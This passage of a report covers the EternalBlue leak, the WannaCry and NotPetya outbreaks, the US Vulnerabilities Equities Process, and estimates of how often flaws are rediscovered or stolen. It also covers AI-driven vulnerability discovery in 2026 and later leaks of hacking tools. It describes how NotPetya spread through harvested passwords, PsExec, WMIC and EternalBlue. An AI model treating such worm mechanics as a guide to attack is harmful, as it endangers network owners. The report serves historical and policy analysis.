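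On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, told the trusts to install the patch. It could not compel them, and the department had no formal way of checking whether they had done it. Before the outbreak, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

Old software was a smaller part of the problem than many people assumed. Most infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment used Windows XP, including some MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm on XP, the exploit tended to crash the computer instead of infecting it. Trusts could also have protected unpatched machines by blocking file-sharing traffic at their firewalls.

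### How NotPetya spread

The attackers behind NotPetya tampered with the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax-accounting program used by companies in Ukraine, so that its updater installed the worm on customers' computers. Investigators had only circumstantial evidence of this until Microsoft observed the M.E.Doc updater launching NotPetya at about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes what the worm did next.

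NotPetya searched the infected computer for the passwords and open sessions of people who had used it. It then looked for other machines on the network, and on some servers it could get a list of every computer the server had assigned an address to. It copied itself to those machines through ordinary file sharing and started the copies with PsExec or WMIC, tools that administrators use to run programs remotely. The March patch did not protect against this, because the worm logged in with a valid password. As the podcast Darknet Diaries explains, each new machine gave the worm more passwords to try on the next.

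NotPetya also carried EternalBlue and EternalRomance, which it used against machines without the patch. It did not try the exploits from an infected computer that was running certain programs, presumably to avoid setting off security software. Its developers seem to have accepted this limit because the password method might still work.

On each machine, NotPetya encrypted documents and other files. If it had full control, it also overwrote the part of the disk that starts Windows, scheduled a restart for 10 to 60 minutes later and displayed a fake disk-check message. A ransom note followed, but the security company Zscaler states that the attackers never meant victims to be able to recover their data.

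No researcher found a switch that would stop NotPetya everywhere. Creating a file named "perfc" in the Windows folder protected a computer, but somebody had to do it on each machine before the worm arrived. The main limit on the outbreak was the worm's own design. NotPetya searched local networks instead of random internet addresses, and the restart usually disabled an infected machine, along with the copy running on it, within an hour. Palo Alto Networks reported that the worm reached other countries largely through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine.

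Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered NotPetya, and saw infections in another 64 countries. The count came from Microsoft's security software, so it probably includes some machines where the software blocked the worm and leaves out machines without the software. Microsoft confirmed in a follow-up post, copied to the MalwareTips forum, that NotPetya was less widespread than WannaCry. NotPetya cost more because it wiped out whole corporate networks and victims couldn't recover their data by decrypting it.

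### What the outbreaks cost

The most reliable figures for NotPetya's financial damage come from companies that had to explain their results to investors. The Danish shipping company Maersk said in August 2017 that it expected to lose $200 million to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck reported that NotPetya had reduced its 2017 sales by about $260 million and caused about $285 million in other costs, after some insurance payments. FedEx, whose European subsidiary TNT Express lost many of its systems, put the effect on one quarter at $300 million and later gave a total of around $400 million.

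These amounts measure different things, because lost sales are not the same as lost profit and a company has good reason to count its losses more generously in an insurance claim. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, more than twice the sum of the two amounts in its accounts for 2017.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's global damage is $10 billion. Tom Bossert, who was President Trump's homeland security adviser during the outbreak, confirmed that estimate to Wired in 2018, but the government did not publish a calculation. The losses that Maersk, Merck and FedEx reported add up to roughly $1.2 billion, so most of the $10 billion must come from other victims or from assumptions about them. Estimates for WannaCry range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, produced the highest estimate within days of the outbreak. By mid-June,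 victims had made 327 payments to WannaCry's operators, worth about $130,000.

The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. North Korea and Russia deny responsibility. If the attributions are right, both states reused a tool made by an agency of a third state, whose own law had exempted that agency.

### Without the leaked exploit

WannaCry comes close to a natural experiment, because the attackers used it both before and after they had EternalBlue. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* describes an attack on 10 February 2017 that infected more than 100 computers in one organisation within two minutes. The attackers had stolen passwords from the network and used a separate program to copy the ransomware from machine to machine. Between late March and April they attacked at least five more organisations.

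These attacks could spread quickly inside a network, but they took a lot of work to prepare. In one case the attackers broke into a computer and collected passwords, returned three days later to scan the network, and waited two more days before they began copying the ransomware to other machines. They would have had to repeat this for every new victim. The version released on 12 May was almost the same program. The main change was that it used EternalBlue, which let the worm spread to other victims' networks by itself, without stolen passwords.

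Without the exploit, WannaCry would probably have remained a minor ransomware campaign. The group could have tried to write its own exploit, since the March patch showed skilled programmers where to look for the flaw. But turning a flaw in the Windows kernel into something reliable enough for a worm is difficult. It took the NSA years to stop EternalBlue from crashing its targets. The Shadow Brokers had published finished code, and three days before the outbreak the security company RiskSense released its own version for testing networks. There is no need to assume that WannaCry's authors used RiskSense's version to see that the work had become much easier since March. (Symantec tied the attacks to Lazarus, a hacking group that others link to North Korea, but thought they looked more like ordinary crime than a state operation.)

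NotPetya is harder to judge because nobody has published a count of how many victims it infected by each method. The best evidence comes from a company that wanted to know what NotPetya would have done to its network. At the end of June 2017, it asked the security firm NCC Group to rebuild the worm without the destructive part and with a record of how it moved between machines. *EternalGlue part one* (Whitehouse, 2017) explains the design, which included a list of permitted targets and a working kill switch.

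NCC Group ran its first live test on an engineering network that the client had isolated from its other systems. The rebuilt worm started on one machine with an ordinary user's permissions. Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* reports that it found three unpatched machines and took full control of them. Within ten minutes it had used stolen passwords to spread through the department's network, and two minutes later it had infected the server that manages everyone's accounts. When the client stopped the test after 45 minutes, the worm had compromised all 107 machines.

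The exploit may therefore have taken only three of the 107 machines directly, but it gave the worm access to machines where it could steal the powerful password it needed. A test on the company's main network went similarly. The worm searched for half an hour before it found an unpatched computer in Switzerland. A security setting then slowed it, until a configuration mistake in a software-development network let it take more than 200 machines in 15 minutes.

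According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCC Group researchers concluded that the worm did not spread when it started from an ordinary account on a fully patched network. They concluded that it was certain to spread, with or without the exploit, when it started from an account with administrator rights over other machines. How much NotPetya needed EternalBlue in June 2017 therefore depends on its permissions on the first computers it infected in each company and on how many nearby machines lacked the patch. Many office workers had administrator rights at the time, and the M.E.Doc updater may have had them too.

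These tests are a limited guide to the real outbreak. They involved one company, which had had more time to install the patch than NotPetya's victims did, and the researchers had to modify the worm to get it past the company's antivirus software. Whitehouse adds that EternalBlue sometimes worked in as few as one attempt in ten. A network in June 2017 would have had more unpatched machines, and probably more administrators' passwords in memory.

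Without the leak, NotPetya would probably still have done serious damage in Ukraine, because the attackers already had access to M.E.Doc's customers and a way of spreading that no patch could stop. It would also have crossed borders in companies where one password gave access to machines in many countries. Some networks would have escaped because the worm could not have spread beyond the first computer it infected. It is therefore reasonable to blame the leak for most of WannaCry's damage but only for an unknown share of NotPetya's. Adding the two global totals overstates the cost of EternalBlue, possibly by billions of dollars.

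### Baltimore and later use

EternalBlue is also blamed for an attack in which it probably played no part. In May 2019 ransomware called RobbinHood disabled much of Baltimore's city government, and the New York Times reported that EternalBlue had been a key component. The story was striking because the NSA is headquartered a short drive from the city. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, then said the agency had told him there was no evidence that the exploit had played a role. The agency had an interest in saying so, but Joe Stewart, an independent malware analyst, examined a sample of RobbinHood and found neither EternalBlue nor any other means of spreading by itself. The attackers could have used the exploit separately to move around the network, but Stewart thought this unlikely.

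There is much better evidence that others kept using EternalBlue. In 2017 criminals built it into programs that secretly use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. WannaCry also remained active. In December 2017 a second report by Kryptos Logic, also titled *WannaCry* (2017), counted about 900 million attacks, from millions of internet addresses, that the kill switch had prevented since May. The total includes repeated attempts by the same machines, but it means that many owners had not removed the worm or, presumably, installed the patch. In August 2018 a variant spread to 10,000 machines at the chip manufacturer TSMC and temporarily shut down several of its factories.

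The security company ESET reported in May 2019, two years after the outbreak, that it was blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to use EternalBlue every day. Almost a million computers on the internet still offered the old version of SMB that the exploit attacks. Some of the attempts may have come from companies testing their own networks, and some of those computers may have had the patch.

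## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the dispute over secret flaws, 2008 to 2026

In February 2010, probably before the NSA began using EternalBlue, the US government adopted a written procedure for deciding which vulnerabilities to report, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. Most agencies did not follow it until 2014. "Equities" is Washington's word for the interests that each agency has at stake in a decision. A flaw in Windows gives the NSA a way into foreign computers and foreign spies a way into American ones, so the government has reasons both to keep it secret and to get it fixed.

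### From a classified plan to a public charter

The VEP grew out of a classified directive on cybersecurity that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. The directive required agencies to plan how their offensive work could help defend American systems, and the officials who wrote the plan recommended a common procedure for handling newly found flaws. A working group spent much of the next two years on the details.

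Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how agencies failed to follow the procedure between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter that the NSA reviewed its own discoveries but did not bring them to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The NSA was already using EternalBlue for part of this time, so other agencies probably had no chance to argue for telling Microsoft about the flaw when the NSA first decided to keep it secret.

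The process became public because of Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. After researchers revealed the flaw in April 2014, Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this and said that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw. To support the denial, it revealed that a formal process existed and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". By then the White House had begun to make the other agencies take part.

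In 2016 the government released a censored copy of the 2010 document in response to a lawsuit. Civil-liberties groups objected that only government agencies had a vote and that nobody outside those agencies checked their decisions. The board had to write an annual report but did not have to show it to Congress. In May 2017, five days after WannaCry began, two senators introduced a bill to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass the bill.

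The Trump administration published a new charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarding exploits and the government's loss of hacking tools that others then used in worldwide attacks. The 2010 version emphasised the government's interests. The new one puts the public's interest and the security of important systems first unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

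### How a flaw moves through the process

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. Some use exploits, including the CIA, the Defense Department (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command) and the Justice Department (which includes the FBI). The Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury mainly have networks or industries to protect. The State Department, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence hold the remaining seats. These roles overlap, because the NSA also protects military networks and Homeland Security includes the Secret Service, which investigates computer crime. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, and a National Security Council official oversees the process.

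An agency that finds a new, publicly unknown flaw sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, the agencies discuss the case, and the board votes if they cannot reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the product's maker. When no agency objects, the maker can therefore learn of the flaw in under three weeks.

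If the board withholds a flaw, it reviews the decision every year until it changes its mind or the flaw becomes public. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it, according to Zero Day. The board can also take a middle course by restricting how agencies use the flaw, warning only selected organisations, or informing the maker by unspecified "indirect means".

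An annex to the charter lists what the board should consider. The defensive factors are how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to make disclosure worthwhile. The board also considers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work and military operations, and whether other methods could produce the same results. Finally, it considers how the government's relations with companies and foreign partners could suffer if they learned that it had kept the flaw.

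EternalBlue would have scored very high on both sides, and the charter has no formula for weighing such a case. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge how dangerous a flaw is. They may know how many direct customers run a program but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or bank machines. An agency has to make the same judgement with less information, and it can't ask the maker for help without revealing the flaw.

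### Flaws that the board never reviews

Agencies buy some of the software flaws they hold, and a seller who wants to sell the same flaw to other customers will ask for a non-disclosure agreement. The board does not review flaws that the government holds under such an agreement, or flaws that a foreign government has shared under a memorandum of understanding. An agency must report each excluded flaw to the chair and tell all members how many it has excluded.

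The exception for purchases makes the board least able to disclose the flaws that other people are most likely to have already, because sellers insist on secrecy so that they can supply other customers. Excluding flaws shared by allies is easier to defend, since a partner that expected Washington to disclose its discoveries would stop sharing them. But it also means that two allies could each keep a flaw the other had found, without considering disclosure as they would have to for their own discoveries.

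An agency can also buy the use of an exploit without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a man who took part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The process also covers only vulnerabilities. DoublePulsar, the backdoor that EternalBlue delivered, and FuzzBunch, the program that NSA operators used to launch exploits, did not themselves depend on an unknown flaw in Windows. If the board had reviewed the whole kit, it could have told Microsoft about the flaws that the exploits used, but it would have had no reason to consider the other tools.

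### Thirty-nine disclosures

The government has published detailed figures for only one year. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. The board had reviewed 29 of them for the first time and reconsidered the other ten from earlier years. The one-page appendix does not include how many of the 39 vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

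Before this, officials had said only that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through review. If that rate held in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would imply about 32 new flaws, of which the board kept about three. This would be consistent with a 2016 estimate by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, that the government added a single-digit number of flaws to its collection each year and held dozens in all. But the calculation depends on a percentage that nobody outside the government can check, and it leaves out the flaws that the board never reviews.

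An agency can also disclose a high share of the flaws it finds and still keep the most dangerous ones, because the disclosure rate counts every flaw equally. If the agency already has another way in, it has little reason to fight to keep a flaw in an obscure program, but it has strong reason to fight for one like EternalBlue.

The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative because the board must have voted to keep each of them secret at least once. Moussouris inferred that at every earlier review, the members had decided the risk had not grown enough for the government to stop using them. Nobody has said what changed in 2023. If the government found that others were exploiting the same flaws, that would help show how often secret flaws stay secret.

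Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law. Each year the intelligence agencies must send a classified report to the two intelligence committees and produce an unclassified appendix, and editions of the appendix go back to 2018. Senator Ron Wyden released the 2023 appendix around the end of the Biden administration, and no later edition appears to be public. An aide to Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public still did not know how often the agencies that use exploits outvoted the agencies that defend networks. The president can change the rest of the process if he notifies the committees. Healey thought the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, might keep flaws secret by default and disclose them only for a particular reason.

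The process was still in place in September 2026, when *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) called for changes to it because AI was about to uncover large numbers of new vulnerabilities.

### Stolen missiles

On 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the attack on governments' stockpiling of software flaws. He compared the theft of the NSA's exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He had already proposed an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would report flaws to software makers instead of storing, selling or using them.

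The comparison with a stolen missile understates the problem in one way, because thousands of people can use a stolen exploit at the same time, while a missile can be fired only once. The NSA had also made its decision on behalf of hospitals and companies that knew nothing about it and would suffer most of the harm if it went wrong.

The history of the patch also supports Smith. The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using EternalBlue, the patch would have been about five years old, and many slow organisations would have installed it or replaced their computers by then. Windows XP users would also have received the patch for free, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014.

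Microsoft had an interest in blaming the NSA, because doing so drew attention away from the faulty code it had written, although Smith did accept that the company had the first responsibility for fixing its products. The missile comparison also leaves out a difference that favours the government. In March 2017 Microsoft could nearly disarm the stolen exploit by sending potential victims a patch to install, which nobody can do with a stolen missile.

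Rick Ledgett, who had retired that spring as the NSA's deputy director, answered the critics in August. He rejected the idea that the government should disclose every vulnerability it holds. His main point about the outbreaks was that a patch had been available before both. On this view, the victims were harmed because they had not updated their software, and a different policy on secret flaws would not have changed that.

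The strongest arguments for keeping flaws secret concern the harm that disclosure would do. An agency cannot monitor a foreign weapons programme or a terrorist group through computers it cannot enter. If the United States reported every flaw it found, its rivals would receive the patches too, and would keep using the flaws they had found themselves. Attackers could also study each patch to learn what it fixed, then attack machines that had not installed it.

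China's conduct since then partly supports this warning. In *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, Che describes a 2021 law requiring any company in China that learns of a flaw to tell a government ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports go into a database that Chinese spy agencies can see. In 2021 an Alibaba employee reported a very serious flaw to the American foundation responsible for the software, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba. But Che considers the law a response to American hoarding, which the Snowden documents had exposed in 2013. If that is correct, American hoarding helped create the competition that officials now cite as a reason to keep flaws secret.

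Ledgett's argument is more convincing against a rule that would require the government to disclose every flaw than as a defence of keeping EternalBlue for more than five years. Someone could accept that the NSA needs to keep some flaws secret and still think it should have disclosed one that was present on so many of the world's office computers.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Much of the dispute depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already holds in secret. NSA officials used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws they thought no rival could find or exploit. Keeping such flaws did little harm if the officials were usually right and the agency did not lose them, but it left the United States open to attack if others soon found the same flaws. Two research teams published estimates of how often rediscovery happens in 2017, using very different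 data.

The first came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the collection covered the years 2002 to 2016, the researchers did not name the supplier, and more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. They worked out how long each flaw had lasted and how many had become public through somebody else's work.

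The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to the findings Durusau quotes on his blog. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile. This is much lower than the share of exploits that stopped working, because an exploit can also fail when the maker rewrites the faulty code for some other reason. The Intercept (2017) noted that severe flaws were no shorter-lived than minor ones, and flaws in widely used programs were no shorter-lived than those in rare ones, which makes it harder for a board to estimate how long a particular flaw will remain secret.

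Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about a foreign agency finding them and telling nobody. The 5.7 per cent would not include those secret discoveries. But many of the people who publish flaws are no threat to anyone, so the figure could be either too low or too high as a measure of the risk.

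For *Taking Stock*, the second team (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched records of flaws reported to software makers for cases in which different people had reported the same one. The first version of the study, published in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption program OpenSSL, according to Naked Security, a blog run by the security company Sophos. The team estimated that other people rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. It suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days that defenders caught in use each year. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was this high, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly.

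Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) announced in *What You See Is What You Get* that two mistakes had affected those numbers. In the revised version of October 2017, Herr and colleagues put the overall rate at 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. News articles from July still give the older range of 15 to 20 per cent.

Even the revised rate is more than twice RAND's, but the two studies sampled different flaws. Companies pay rewards for flaws in Chrome and Android, so hundreds of people look for them at once, often with the same tools. RAND's collection came from people who made a living finding flaws that others had missed. Government stockpiles probably resemble RAND's collection more closely, although EternalBlue exploited a flaw in a product that many outsiders examined.

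### Keeping a flaw for five years

A low yearly chance of rediscovery adds up when an agency keeps a flaw for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. At RAND's rate, a flaw has a 5.7 per cent chance each year of being disclosed by an outsider, so the chance of at least one rediscovery in five years is about 25 per cent (1 − 0.943⁵). At 15 per cent a year, the bottom of the range in the first Harvard paper, the five-year chance is about 56 per cent. At the revised rate of 12.7 per cent, it is about 49 per cent.

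This method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the risk is the same every year. Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came in the first month. A new testing tool might lead several people to the same flaw at once and then leave the remaining flaws as hard to find as before. If nobody ever rediscovered a flaw after its first year, the five-year figure would stay at about 13 per cent instead of rising to 49. But rediscoveries may also come early because makers fix many reported flaws within weeks, after which nobody has a reason to report them again. A flaw unknown to the maker stays open, so people can still find it years later. The studies do not show which effect is larger.

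Neither team measured theft, which was how the Shadow Brokers' exploits got out. If *r* is the yearly chance of rediscovery, *t* is the yearly chance of theft, and the two are independent, the chance that a flaw is no longer secret after *n* years is 1 − [(1 − *r*)(1 − *t*)]ⁿ. The table below gives this chance after five years, using illustrative theft rates.

| Yearly chance of theft | Rediscovery at 5.7% (RAND) | Rediscovery at 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | Rediscovery at 15% (Herr and colleagues, first version) |
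|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 49% | 56% |
| 2% | 33% | 54% | 60% |
| 5% | 42% | 61% | 66% |
| 10% | 56% | 70% | 74% |

With a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, RAND's low estimate of rediscovery produces the same five-year risk as the 15 per cent estimate without theft. Someone who accepts RAND's figures can therefore still think it dangerous to keep a flaw secret for long, if the agency is bad at keeping secrets. A realistic theft rate is hard to estimate. The NSA and the CIA each lost a large collection in the ten years to 2017, which makes two losses in twenty agency-years, or 10 per cent a year. But two cases are very few, and choosing a decade because it contains both inflates the estimate. The count also leaves out any thefts that nobody has noticed, which would make the true rate higher.

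Rediscovery and theft also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. An agency with 50 exploits would lose about three a year at RAND's rate of rediscovery, and the software's makers would patch them one at a time. If the agency had a 5 per cent chance each year of having the whole stockpile stolen, it would lose two or three exploits a year on average, but it would lose none in most years and all 50 at once in a year with a theft. The thief would also have working code, whereas someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to write an exploit for it.

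### Bulk discovery in 2026

Both studies describe a time when people found most flaws by hand or with fairly simple tools. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that can search large amounts of code for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview with another Anthropic model to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox. A ProPublica article republished by Techdirt described a Microsoft presentation in which managers said the model had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, in April alone.

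The totals for the project vary because they count different things. In June the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gave Anthropic's figure of 23,019 findings in more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the projects' maintainers, and only 97 had patches. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* gave a figure of more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, apparently from the organisations taking part. Many of these flaws had been in the code for years.

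Exploits have also become cheaper to write. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. EternalBlue also attacked the Windows kernel, and former NSA operators told the New York Times in 2019 that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview started from flaws that were already public, and an exploit that works in a test may still crash many real targets. Even so, a foreign agency no longer needs a large staff of experts to start developing exploits.

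There is already some evidence that AI leads different people to the same flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives the example of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst who was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same serious flaw in an online shop. In another case, a researcher agreed with the makers of several Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it.

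These are anecdotes, and nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with data from 2026. The shop's flaw may also have been easier to find than those an intelligence agency would keep. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to a hypothetical 50 per cent, someone else would know about 97 per cent of flaws after five years. Keeping flaws for years would then make little sense, even for an agency whose files never leaked.

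Attackers have not yet exploited most of the newly discovered flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Google's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but the researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. They recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

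The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from eight in 2025 to eleven in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 for August. Google's researchers attributed most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and thought attackers might be using AI to study patches. They also found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. That difference may simply reflect what researchers ask the AI to examine. An AI agent found one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

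VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws it attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, that is about the same rate as for flaws in general. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed 126 of the Project Glasswing findings, and attackers had exploited one. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, thought the newest models were so far helping defenders more than attackers.

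The flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, were more worrying. In August 2026 researchers at a Californian security company found them with an OpenAI model and told PHP's developers, who quietly prepared a fix. Break-in attempts began before the developers could announce the fix in October, and attack code circulated online. The NSA issued a warning. Che does not establish how the attackers learned of the flaws. The attackers might have found them independently, noticed the developers' changes to the code, or heard from somebody who knew. This would be a clear example of rapid rediscovery only if they found the flaws independently. Otherwise, the secret got out during repairs.

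### Whether secrecy or disclosure still works

Faster rediscovery makes a secret flaw less useful and weakens the argument for keeping it, which depends on others not having it. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, governments may run short of exploits. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that police forces would also be affected, since they buy hacking tools to get into encrypted phones. An agency that expects an exploit to last only three months will pay less for it and give up less by reporting the flaw.

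Agencies could respond in a worse way, by using flaws sooner and more often. IT Brief UK notes that an attacker who fears someone else will find the same flaw has a reason to use it quickly. The NSA had a supervisor approve each EternalBlue target. An agency in a hurry would be less willing to do that, and more frequent use would give more targets a chance to copy the exploit.

But if a software maker is likely to find a flaw within weeks using its own AI, a government report gives the public only those extra weeks of protection. Keeping the flaw secret then does less harm than it did in 2012, when Microsoft might not have found it for many years. The balance depends on whether the maker or a hostile agency is likely to find the flaw first. Large companies such as Microsoft and Mozilla have access to the best models, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not, and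 may also have no time to read the models' reports. The government's report could matter most for such programs.

The VEP's timetable looks too slow in either case. The annual review suited flaws that lasted an average of seven years. When eleven people can find one flaw in six weeks, the board needs better evidence for keeping a flaw secret for a year than the assumption that nobody else has noticed it. The board could review its collection every month, or have an AI model search the same software without hints and treat a flaw as compromised if the model found it. The second method would be cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model appeared, although a model's failure to find a flaw would not prove that others could not find it.

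Slow patching is the best objection to disclosure. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Anand needed only 30 minutes and a language model to turn patches for React, a tool for building websites, into a working exploit. Owners take much longer to install patches. Bloomberg Opinion cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws they knew attackers were exploiting. A week after the PHP flaws were announced, operators in the United States had patched just over a quarter of the exposed services, and operators in China had patched 4 per cent. WannaCry had already revealed the problem of slow patching in 2017.

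Disclosure can therefore make some people less safe for a while, which is a reason to release a patch with clear warnings and help for those who can't install it quickly. But this risk is a weak reason to keep the flaw secret, because without a patch even the most careful owner has no protection if someone else finds or steals the exploit. Slow patching may even be a reason to disclose earlier, since owners who need a year to update their machines are better off if that year begins before the exploit gets out.

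The number of reports is also part of the problem. The 39 flaws that the US government disclosed in 2023 would be hard to notice among the 10,740 that became public in August 2026. According to the June forecast that Help Net Security reported, the main constraint is human capacity, because AI can find more flaws than people can check and fix. But an agency that has used a flaw knows that it works and what an attacker can do with it, while most of the other reports that maintainers receive describe flaws that nobody will exploit. A credible warning that a particular flaw is urgent could therefore be more useful in 2026 than it was in 2017, if the agency is willing to give one.

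The US government has started a programme called Gold Eagle, which uses AI to coordinate the handling of newly found flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Choosing what to keep and guarding it

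The VEP governs which flaws the government keeps, but not how it protects them. Under the charter, the board considers the product, the possible harm and the value of the intelligence. It does not limit how many people may open the files, require an agency to separate its exploits from one another, or test whether an employee could carry them out of the building.

The emergency review also does not help when a thief copies an exploit and waits, because it begins only when the government learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw. If someone stole the Shadow Brokers' files in 2013, the board could have reviewed EternalBlue every year until the group appeared in 2016, each time voting on the false assumption that only the NSA and its partners had it.

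A better process could still have reduced the damage. If an agency keeps fewer flaws, a thief can steal fewer, and if it discloses each one after a year or two, a stolen copy of its files soon becomes much less useful. The board could also weigh the chance of theft, and be stricter with an agency that had recently had files stolen. But any flaw it allows an agency to keep could be stolen and used until the maker issues a patch and owners install it.

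## Later leaks of state hacking tools, 2017 to 2026

WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, began publishing the CIA's hacking files five weeks before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Several more leaks have come to light since, and some of the tools came from outside the United States. None of these leaks has caused an outbreak like WannaCry.

### The CIA's Vault 7 files

WikiLeaks named the collection Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA's hacking unit, had copied it in April 2016. His managers had removed some of his access after he quarrelled with a colleague, but he restored it and copied backups of the network where the unit kept its code and manuals. A jury convicted him of espionage and computer-crime offences in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these offences and for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

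The CIA's internal inquiry, part of which Senator Wyden released in 2020, estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the agency evidently had poor records of what had left its network. Staff shared administrators' passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives and had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. The inquiry also concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

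WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, which is probably the main reason Vault 7 did not lead to an outbreak. The documents still revealed some flaws. Cisco studied the documents and found that an attacker could take over more than 300 models of its network switches. It warned customers ten days after the first release but had no patch until May. In November 2017 WikiLeaks published the source code of Hive, a program that CIA operators used to communicate with computers they had already broken into. Researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 caught a modified version of Hive on a decoy machine in 2022 but could not tell who had modified it.

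The CIA itself bore the largest known cost, which prosecutors put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Security companies could also use the documents to recognise the agency's past operations.

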